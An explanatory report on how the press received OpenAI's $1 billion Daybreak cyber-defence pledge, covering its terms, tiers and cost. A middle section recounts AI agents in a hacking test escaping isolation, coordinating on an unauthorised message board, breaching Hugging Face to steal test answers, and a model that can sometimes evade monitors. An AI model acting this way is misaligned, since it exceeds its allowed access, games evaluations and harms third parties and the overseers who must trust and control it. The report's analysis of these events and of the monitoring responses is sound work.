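# How OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak for Frontline Defenders pledge was received

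## What OpenAI pledged and to whom

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion commitment to provide free or discounted access to its cybersecurity models, along with training and technical help. The intended recipients have small security budgets and run essential services such as water, electricity, local government and banking. Daybreak itself, which is a few months older, is OpenAI's program for giving verified defenders access to its models for authorized security work.

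The pledge had a mixed reception. Much of the press discussed it alongside OpenAI's own safety record, because one of the company's AI agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during a test in July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Security practitioners disagreed about how much a capable model helps an organization with few staff and old equipment. Their arguments depend on what the money buys and when someone at the utility has to take over from the models.

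### The terms

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), a post on its website, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships. It aimed to have recipients use the full amount within six months, by about early March 2027. OpenAI planned to start in the United States and extend the offer to partner countries within weeks. On September 23, it said it would give Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure.

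OpenAI described the sum in more than one way. In the post's summary, the $1 billion covers all four items. Further down, OpenAI described it as a billion "in subsidized Daybreak access", and its *Daybreak* web page later advertised "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". A credit is a prepaid balance that a customer can spend only on the seller's products, so a water utility could not use one to hire a technician or replace a controller. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* gave the narrower interpretation, that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. In the announcement, OpenAI did not split the sum between credits and the time of human trainers.

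OpenAI put operators of water and wastewater systems and of the electric grid first on its priority list. The list also includes state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, and open-source maintainers, the often very small teams that look after freely published software on which other programs depend. The last category is "other organizations with limited security resources". Hospitals are not on the list, though OpenAI named health systems among the frontline defenders at the end of the post.

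Organizations on that list must apply through a form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, on which OpenAI warns that expressing interest doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding, model access or a timeline. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*, written for maintainers of the Drupal web software, noted that OpenAI had published no detailed criteria for assessing independent projects.

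The work on offer concerns vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in a piece of software, or in the way someone has set it up, that an attacker can use to get in or to do what the owner never allowed. According to OpenAI, Daybreak can help a team

- review legacy code, the old programs that an organization still runs;
- analyze suspicious activity on its systems;
- find vulnerabilities and validate them, which means checking that a suspected flaw is real;
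- rank the most serious risks;
- write fixes and test them.

The list ends with a tested fix, which someone still has to install on a running system. In its August post *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI wrote that a vulnerability report does not protect an organization, and that protection comes when the fix reaches production. Installation may mean an update and a restart at a bank or a town hall, but at a waterworks it may involve operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. OpenAI's list did not distinguish office computers from OT, and practitioners later emphasized that difference.

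### Daybreak and its two tiers

Accounts differ on whether Daybreak began in May or June 2026. OpenAI introduced it on May 11 in a social media post that DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* reproduced, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) covered the launch the next day. The June date comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), a June 22 post that said the company was "expanding" the program. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) had already described the underlying idea in April, in a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber that gives users more powerful capabilities as OpenAI gains more grounds to trust them.

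OpenAI introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on August 10 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The company restricts its models in two ways. Filters outside the model screen requests about hacking and block those that look dangerous, including some legitimate defensive work. The model is also trained to refuse certain requests, even if the filters let them through. Blue removes the filters for approved users of the company's mainline models, which in August included GPT-5.6 Sol. Red gives access to a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often and to perform better at specialized work such as turning a known flaw into a working attack.

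OpenAI measured the gap with an internal test of requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login check and chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests under normal conditions and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, whose refusals had drawn complaints from researchers.

These figures measure willingness more than skill. On another internal test, which rewarded finding serious flaws and writing them up well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the mainline model. OpenAI guessed that this was because it sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. A small utility that mostly needs a clear account of what is wrong may therefore lose little by staying on Blue, which OpenAI recommends as the starting point for most defenders. Red suits teams that are authorized to attack systems to test them, and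 few of the pledge's intended recipients have such a team.

For both tiers, OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use, restricts it to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since September 1, it has also required hardware security keys for individual accounts. It advises customers to run the models in isolated environments, cut off from the open internet and from sensitive production systems. The advice is sound, but it leaves customers to build those environments.

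When OpenAI made the pledge, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak. The users OpenAI named were cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement agencies. Most cybersecurity companies employ specialists that a rural water district lacks, so Daybreak's use so far is weak evidence of how the pledge's new recipients will fare.

### How the access is supposed to reach people

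OpenAI grouped its domestic work under the name Daybreak for America. The main new element is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs for US state, local, tribal and territorial bodies. MS-ISAC has thousands of members, including utilities, public hospitals, schools and police. It warns them about threats and helps them respond to attacks. The pilot gives a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders guided training along with access to Daybreak.

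OpenAI has also been holding meetings with utilities. The second, in the week of the announcement, drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, who together serve more than half of the US population. Help Net Security pointed out that this figure covers the utilities that attended and doesn't show how many of them use the models.

Customers can also use OpenAI's cyber models without direct access, through the Daybreak Defense Network. Its members are security vendors and consultancies that build the models into what they already sell, and on September 3 they announced more than 35 such products and services. The network grew out of a partner program that OpenAI started in June, and its members include Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, IBM and Accenture. In some cases the model works inside a product, and in others the partner's staff operate it for the customer, for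 instance to test defenses or help after a break-in. Either way, OpenAI said, access to the underlying model stays with the partner, who agrees the limits of the job with the customer and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

IT leaders can now get Daybreak either from OpenAI or from a participating vendor, as Mboizi (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. The vendor route may be more practical for an organization without security specialists, since it comes with people who know how to read the output. But OpenAI presented the partner products as a way to reach "the enterprise", and did not say in the announcement how much of a vendor's fees the subsidy would cover. A community bank that already pays one of the partners could benefit quickly, while a town without a security vendor would first need to find and pay for one.

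### The "defender's window"

OpenAI justifies the six-month hurry with an argument it calls the defender's window. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave the fullest version in *The Defender's Window*, a mid-August essay on his personal blog. He wrote that every organization has old flaws nobody has had time to find, such as bugs deep in its software, forgotten permissions and leaked passwords, and that AI models are making them much easier to find and exploit. The same models can find and repair these flaws, he argued, so the outcome depends on whether defenders or attackers find them first.

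OpenAI had tried to give defenders a head start by releasing its strongest cyber capabilities only to people it trusted. Brockman conceded that the head start was short. Other companies had since published open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, and he estimated that their cyber abilities were only a few months behind the best. In the long run he expected AI to favor defense, because models could write much safer code and could prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a given kind. Defenders have a window before attackers get comparable tools, and they should use it to fix old flaws.

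Brockman used his own website as an example. He asked ChatGPT, running a publicly available model, to assess the site's security, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, many of which he thought were probably not exploitable on their own. It then fixed them in an hour, largely by changing settings in his browser. The example shows how much tedious work a model can take over, but the site was simple and static, and its owner could approve every change on the spot and would have lost little if one had gone wrong. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* mocked the remedy in its headline but granted that Brockman might be right about the danger.

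The argument depends on defenders fixing vulnerabilities as fast as they are found. OpenAI had written in June that defenders were overwhelmed with findings and that the bottleneck was now patching. If so, a head start in finding flaws helps only organizations that can also fix them. Most of the practitioners' later disagreement about the pledge was about patching.

On August 27 OpenAI made this argument in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its signers warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies had signed by the day of publication, including OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Google as well as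 Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, banks and insurers. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) also listed Visa and Mastercard. The count soon passed 150, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* noted that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agent had breached, had signed.

The signers made requests of four groups. They urged every organization to treat security as an emergency and fix its worst weaknesses first, using cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. For systems that cannot be patched without interrupting an essential service, they recommended other protective controls. They asked security vendors to help infrastructure operators install AI tools and check the fixes, and governments to pay for cyber defense, starting with essential services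 that "lack the staff or budget to act". They asked the leading AI companies for "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", above all for infrastructure defenders with few resources.

One week later, OpenAI announced a program with nearly the same elements, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* noted the connection. In that sense, OpenAI was answering a request it had published itself. The warning carries more weight because competitors and customers also signed it, though many of the signers sell AI or security products and stand to gain if others heed it.

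Brockman presented the pledge at a summit at OpenAI's headquarters, attended by 300 security leaders according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* reported that the guests would be enterprise security chiefs from Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, so most of the audience did not come from the organizations the pledge is for. Brockman said that security leaders he had heard from typically thought the world might be heading for a time when "critical infrastructure outages are just a way of life", and when a city's loss of water for a week "just kind of happens". The technology news site The Register quoted the remarks in an article excerpted by Autobound (2026), a sales-intelligence company.

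Brockman presented the line as a secondhand impression of what worried executives think might happen, but attackers had hit US water systems that summer. At the same event, Eric Wallace, who leads OpenAI's work on training and testing its models' cybersecurity skills, introduced the company's newest model, Astra, as the "world's most capable model for cybersecurity".

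## How the press linked the pledge to OpenAI's safety record

Reporters who wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI faced scrutiny over safety had that summer's events in mind. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In August, OpenAI slowed some of its training while it tightened its controls. On September 3, the day of the pledge, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at the top level of cyber risk.

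### The breach of Hugging Face

The public first learned of the break-in on July 16, when Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI system had entered some of the machines that run the company's live service and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys that services use to identify themselves. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose model was behind the attack.

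Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. It had been measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires models to find and exploit software flaws. To test the limits of the models' ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it applies for customers. It had meant to keep the test environment off the open internet, but the agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task) got out. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in to look for them.

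According to Hugging Face's later technical timeline, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, within a campaign that ran from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, traces the trouble inside OpenAI to May 12, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal server. The server became an unauthorized message board. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, along with internet access that the company had not allowed.

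According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, another warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out the server. OpenAI revoked their credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet by the next day. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the later activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

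The agents did all this to score well on a test. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the right answers by cheating, and carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring would also check how they had got them. Some agents that came across the message board judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

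OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in testing or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also began to isolate its test environments more strictly, restrict their internet access and train models to stop when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

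### Astra's rating and the August slowdown

Astra's rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for grading dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, when given only the goal.

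On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this standard. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model did. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and, separately, gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

The rating measures ability, but OpenAI also reported an improvement in behavior. It had built tests, modeled on the July incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without customer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. Astra also had no part in the July breach. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, reports that the model can sometimes evade its monitors, a finding that came largely from tests in which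 OpenAI had told it to.

OpenAI had announced the slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the breach and Astra's likely rating. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

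OpenAI had partly ended the slowdown by the time of the pledge. It restarted the large run on August 28 and continued to hold back only some smaller experimental runs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had considered the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same article named several senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of ethics and its head of safety systems.

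### What each outlet claimed

Most outlets claimed only that these events coincided with the pledge. Readers who see the two reported together may still conclude that OpenAI made the pledge because it was under pressure, or suspect that it wanted to distract people from its safety record.

The Straits Times carried Reuters' story with "amid AI safety scrutiny" in the headline, and the text mentioned the breach, Astra's release, the August slowdown and similar incidents at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The only reason Reuters gave for the pledge was growing concern about AI-enabled attacks, which was also the reason OpenAI gave. The word "amid" in the headline suggests a connection between the pledge and the safety scrutiny, but the article doesn't argue for one.

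The Register also linked the pledge to OpenAI's safety record through timing, in the story that Autobound excerpted. It wrote that the initiative came "as OpenAI faces scrutiny over its models' safety", and that "all of this civic-minded work" came as the company introduced Astra. "Civic-minded" is a little sarcastic here.

Cybersecurity Dive gave the Hugging Face breach less weight. It first described July attacks by suspected Iran-linked hackers on drinking water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states, which led to several temporary water shutoffs. It then added that OpenAI was "also facing heightened scrutiny" over the breach. A reader would more naturally take the attacks as the reason for the program and the breach as background on the company.

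Politico's coverage was more pointed. Mak (2026), in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, wrote that OpenAI had been talking to power companies about security during "a continuing series of revelations" about its own products' part in a cyberattack. In the next sentence, he wrote that OpenAI's chief executive had offered one possible solution, the company's own cyber services. Together, the two sentences suggest that OpenAI was selling protection against a danger its own products had just demonstrated. Mak's evidence, the dates of the meetings and OpenAI's account of them, shows what the company offered and when, but not why.

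The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* raised the question of motive most explicitly. "The timing is the part that invites questions," it wrote. OpenAI had paused one model over cyber risk, shipped another trained to refuse less, and was now pairing its most capable release with its largest defensive commitment. The Next Web added that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and so had an interest in showing that its models had visible guardrails. That is a good reason to ask about OpenAI's motive, but it doesn't show what the motive was, and The Next Web did not claim that it did.

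Its contrast between the models could also mislead. OpenAI paused work on Astra, but the model it trained to refuse less was GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model in Daybreak Red. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more, and in the company's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's use for advanced security work to a small group of testers at first and extend it through Daybreak Blue later. So on the day of the pledge, OpenAI was not offering the new recipients the full abilities that had earned Astra its rating.

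Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities*, an article for Security Affairs, left out the breach and focused on Astra. He thought the same-day release showed a "tension" in OpenAI's position, because it was building tools that work for attack as well as defense and betting that defenders should get them faster. OpenAI would probably accept that description, since it wrote in its July disclosure that advanced cyber capabilities must develop alongside stronger safeguards and defensive tools.

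A few outlets claimed that concern about AI safety prompted the pledge. According to The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026), the company was "responding directly to rising anxieties over AI safety", as well as to autonomous threats and malicious hacking. The sentence gives no source for the motive. It also conflates fear of criminals, which OpenAI gave as its reason, with fear of OpenAI's own models, which the announcement did not mention.

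Axios came close to the same claim in its preview of the September 3 event. It named "OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face" and the attacks on water systems as sources of concern about utilities, and wrote that the announcement was coming "as OpenAI responds to security concerns surrounding its models". But in its launch story, Axios mentioned neither the breach nor Astra. It attributed the growing danger to rapid progress in open-weight models, and its main reservation was about staffing. The launch story follows OpenAI's own explanation more closely, perhaps only because Axios by then had an announcement to summarize.

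Three outlets did not mention OpenAI's safety record. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* largely summarized the announcement under an approving headline. Help Net Security was more skeptical, but its doubts were about what the figures measured. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* covered the MS-ISAC pilot for state and local government readers, with MS-ISAC's loss of federal support as background.

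Those readers had a practical reason to want to know about the July breach. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among those OpenAI offered in August through Daybreak Blue, with some filters removed. Organizations that used it would be letting it examine their code and settings.

OpenAI says the July agents ran without the standing instructions, automatic review of actions and other protections that customers get. In tests after the incident, it found that the usual ChatGPT setup could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the results don't show how the model behaves in every setup a Daybreak customer might build. Still, an article that reported both the breach and OpenAI's reply would have better informed a town deciding whether to apply.

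### Whether OpenAI was answering its critics

OpenAI was under public pressure by September. Forlini (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, a Fortune article of August 7, that the crisis was costing the company millions. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reported that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

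Daybreak and the trusted access scheme behind it, however, were older than the breach. By Mak's account, OpenAI's talks with power companies began on July 20, a day before it admitted its role in the breach. In its September 3 announcement, OpenAI named neither Hugging Face nor Astra. It presented the pledge as building on an earlier offer of Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in free credits for states and utilities affected by the recent attacks on water systems.

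The announcement also mentioned the previous week's open letter, which Infosecurity Magazine linked to the pledge. The letter is enough to explain the pledge's timing without the breach, although OpenAI controlled the dates of both the letter and the pledge.

However, OpenAI repeatedly used the breach as an argument for equipping defenders. When it admitted responsibility in a July statement, it also encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models. Brockman wrote on his personal blog that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* treated that sentence as more noteworthy than the rest of his post. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* combined the lessons of such incidents with equipping defenders in a single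 proposal.

The press had a factual basis for linking the pledge to OpenAI's safety record. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which relaxes such restrictions for verified defenders.

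Subsidized access to OpenAI's hosted models meets only part of the complaint, because Hugging Face had advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, partly so that stolen credentials and attack data would never leave it. Even so, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, did not treat OpenAI as an adversary. In a comment that OpenAI published with its July statement, he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

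The breach therefore strengthened OpenAI's case for giving defenders access to its models, and the company made that case openly. It's much harder to tell whether criticism of its safety record affected the pledge's size or timing. Nothing OpenAI published settles this, but internal records might, if they show when it chose the $1 billion figure and what else it was considering.

None of these outlets claimed that OpenAI meant the pledge as a distraction, and there is little public evidence that it did. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a long technical report on the breach, and an independent investigation that it had arranged came out the same day. On September 3 itself, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It may still have hoped that the pledge would draw attention away from the bad news, but the pledge did not have that effect on Reuters's coverage.

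Reporters linked the pledge to the safety record in their own voice. None of the articles quotes a safety researcher, legislator or campaigner making that link. The breach had plenty of critics, including David Krueger, the founder of the advocacy group Evitable, who refused to praise OpenAI for disclosing it and said, according to Common Dreams, "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk". But he was talking about the breach, not the pledge, and Toner was talking about the August pause.

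The people reporters quoted on the pledge itself talked about what defenders need. In Cybersecurity Dive, Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, welcomed subsidized access for hospitals. Brian Calkin of the Center for Internet Security, OpenAI's partner in the pilot, described how AI had made attacks easier. Readers were thus left with a suggestion about OpenAI's motives that nobody had argued for, and OpenAI had no specific accusation to answer.

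### Errors in the coverage

The mistakes did not all favor one side. Some made the pledge look bigger or better supported than it was, some made the breach look smaller, and some made Astra look more alarming.

The Next Web wrote that the MS-ISAC pilot would serve defenders "in more than 40 states", but that figure comes from the week's meeting of utility companies. OpenAI said the pilot would serve "an initial group" of defenders and gave no number. The Register correctly used the figure for the meeting, though OpenAI had counted exactly 40 states and the District of Columbia. The Next Web's mistake is more serious because it makes a small trial sound close to a national program.

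Cybersecurity Dive called the pilot a six-month program. OpenAI set no length for the pilot in its announcement, but gave six months as the target for using up the subsidized access.

Paganini made several mistakes. He wrote that a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can meaningfully help someone create cyberweapons. The framework's test is far stricter and requires that the model can do the work on its own against well-defended systems. He also called MS-ISAC "federally supported", although the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security in 2025, as StateScoop reported. And he wrote that more than 150 organizations supported the announcement, but they had joined the open letter a week earlier, which did not commit them to endorsing OpenAI's program.

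Reuters and The Next Web each attributed the breach to a single OpenAI agent. By then METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, had found that roughly 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The Register and Cybersecurity Dive correctly referred to two models, since each agent was a copy of one or the other. But "an agent" suggests that one program escaped, when much of OpenAI's concern was that so many had learned to work together.

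The Register was also too generous in saying that the agents had interpreted their instructions as allowing them to break out. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside its task, and weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Common Dreams objected to the phrase "going rogue", which The Register also used, because OpenAI had given the models the specific task of doing well on a hacking test. The objection is fair in that the agents had not invented their own purpose, but nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

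The Straits Times' version of the Reuters story reported that Astra can at times attempt to evade human monitoring, but left out that OpenAI had mostly seen this after telling the model to try. The story ended with the statement that OpenAI "is slowing down" its development of AI models, though the company had restarted its largest paused training run six days earlier.

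## What $1 billion in credits amounts to

Many readers probably assumed that OpenAI was about to spend $1 billion. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the company had pledged "to spend $1bn" on subsidizing access. TechRadar's headline referred to money, but its article described credits for tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies use to measure and price the use of their models. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI pledges US$1bn to protect critical infrastructure with frontier AI capabilities* (2026) said the sum was going "towards training, cyber uplift, and technical support". The DropTimes was more careful, writing that OpenAI was describing subsidized access "rather than a $1 billion grant fund".

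When a company subsidizes its own product, the subsidy can be measured in several ways. Suppose a water utility has Daybreak check the software behind its billing system, and the work would cost $1,000 at OpenAI's normal price. OpenAI charges the utility $500, and running the model costs OpenAI $300. Someone describing this invented case could honestly give any of four amounts:

- the list price of the usage, $1,000;
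- the discount, $500;
- the cost to OpenAI, $300, which the utility's payment more than covers;
- the benefit to the utility, which could be far more than $1,000 if the check prevents a break-in, and nothing if nobody acts on the results.

Help Net Security read the $1 billion as credit toward OpenAI's own products. If that is right, the figure is based on OpenAI's prices and is either the list price of the usage or the amount of the discount. It doesn't measure what OpenAI will spend or what a recipient will gain.

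### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI had described the $1 billion as covering access, training, support and partnerships, but also as covering access alone. A week later it repeated the broader description, but its Daybreak page still used the narrower one in November.

The difference matters because an hour of a trainer's time costs OpenAI roughly what it pays the trainer, while model usage may cost it much less than the list price. Suppose, for illustration, that $100 million of the pledge paid for people and the other $900 million was free usage that cost OpenAI 30% of list price. OpenAI would spend $370 million, compared with $300 million if the whole pledge were usage. Recipients would also get $100 million worth of hands-on help that the narrower wording does not cover.

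"Subsidized" is also ambiguous, since it can mean free or just cheaper. OpenAI called its summer credits for attacked water systems "no-cost" but did not use that phrase to describe the new commitment. If recipients pay part of the price, the $1 billion could be the full value of what they use or only the part OpenAI pays for. In the first case, OpenAI would be giving less than $1 billion.

The Next Web objected that OpenAI had not said how large a discount the $1 billion represented. Without a list price, it argued, the figure shows how big a gesture OpenAI was making, but not how much recipients stood to gain. The objection was fair on September 3, but OpenAI has since answered part of it. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published on September 10, announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government.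 OpenAI approved every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body for Daybreak Blue at 50% off "standard commercial pricing", and those bodies can also apply for Daybreak Red at full price.

So a standard price exists, and governments know their discount on one of the two tiers. But the agreement does not cover private utilities, community banks, nonprofits or open-source maintainers. OpenAI said the offer "builds upon" the pledge, without saying whether the half-price usage counts toward the $1 billion. If it does, part of the pledge is a discount available to any US government body, even one that isn't short of money. If it doesn't, the pledge is worth less to a town than it appears, because a town that receives $1,000 of free Blue usage, valued at list price, saves only the $500 it would otherwise have paid.

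Applicants can't settle these questions in advance, because OpenAI guarantees them neither funding nor access. OpenAI asks applicants on its form whether they need access, funding or both, as The DropTimes noticed, so it could approve an organization to use Daybreak without funding that use. The form also mentions "partner services", which suggests that some applicants may get help from a security company, though OpenAI has not given a figure for that help.

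### Dividing up the billion

OpenAI wanted recipients to use the full $1 billion in six months, or about $167 million a month. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI told investors it took in $10 billion between July and September 2026. If revenue stayed at that level, the pledge at face value would equal about 5% of six months' revenue.

The amount per recipient depends on how many organizations take part. Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces on the day of the pledge, and The Next Web suggested judging the program by whether that number reaches 20,000. An even split would give $500,000 each to 2,000 organizations, or $50,000 each to 20,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because many existing users are security companies and other organizations the pledge is not meant for, and a large electric utility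 has far more software to check than a village.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees 49,000 community water systems, which supply residents all year round, according to its *Drinking Water Data & Tools Guide*. If they shared the entire $1 billion equally, each would get about $20,400. The real average would be much lower if all of them took part, since the pledge also covers wastewater plants, the electric grid, local governments, banks, nonprofits and software maintainers, and OpenAI intends to extend it abroad. If water systems received a tenth of the total, a share assumed here for illustration and not based on anything OpenAI has published, each would get about $2,040.

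The pledge's cost to OpenAI depends on the cost of running the models. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) relayed a report that OpenAI's "compute margin" had reached 70% in October 2025. This is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, which took the other 30%. If the same ratio held for Daybreak a year later, and recipients paid nothing, $1 billion of usage at list price would cost OpenAI $300 million.

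Broader measures give a higher cost. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, or 58% of its revenue of about $13 billion. The Decoder reported an adjusted gross margin of 33% for the same year, which leaves 67% for costs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimated running costs of $4 billion against revenue of $6 billion, also about 67%. At that rate, $1 billion of usage would cost OpenAI $670 million. All these figures are averages for other products in an earlier period, so the cost of serving Daybreak could fall outside the range.

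They also leave out the sales OpenAI might give up. The Decoder reported that in 2025 OpenAI had to buy more expensive computing capacity at short notice because demand exceeded its expectations. When a company's computers are full, subsidized work takes up hours it could have sold to someone else, so the cost approaches the list price. If the company has spare capacity, the cost may be little more than electricity.

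The table shows the result for three versions of the pledge, with running costs at 30% and 67% of list price. The result changes most if recipients pay half. The calculations assume that recipients use everything OpenAI offers, and leave out training and support.

| Version of the pledge | Usage at list price | Recipients pay | Discount | Running cost at 30% | Running cost at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
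| Usage is free | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion | $300 million | $670 million |
| Half price, and the discounts add up to $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $600 million | $1.34 billion |
| Half price, and the usage adds up to $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $300 million | $670 million |

If the subsidy covers half the price, $1 billion of it buys $2 billion of usage. Recipients would pay OpenAI the other $1 billion, and the company would make $400 million at the lower running cost or lose $340 million at the higher one. A $1 billion subsidy could therefore cost OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars or earn it money, depending on terms it has not published. The half-price discount for governments shows that OpenAI has partial subsidies in mind, but they may not be typical of the pledge. OpenAI's application form refers to credits, which normally cover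 the whole price until they run out. This suggests that many recipients would pay nothing at first.

### Earlier and rival commitments

The pledge is far larger than anything OpenAI had offered defenders before. In April, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits, which pay for using its models through other software, under its Cybersecurity Grant Program. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which work on securing the outside code that programs depend on, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which employ experts in finding vulnerabilities. By August, OpenAI's Daybreak page also listed $17 million in credits and "direct support" for open-source security. The offer to the attacked water systems was worth up to $1 million, and Help Net Security noted that the new pledge was a thousand times that amount.

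These total $28 million, or perhaps less, because Calif and Trail of Bits appear in both the April program and the open-source one. The new pledge is about 36 times $28 million.

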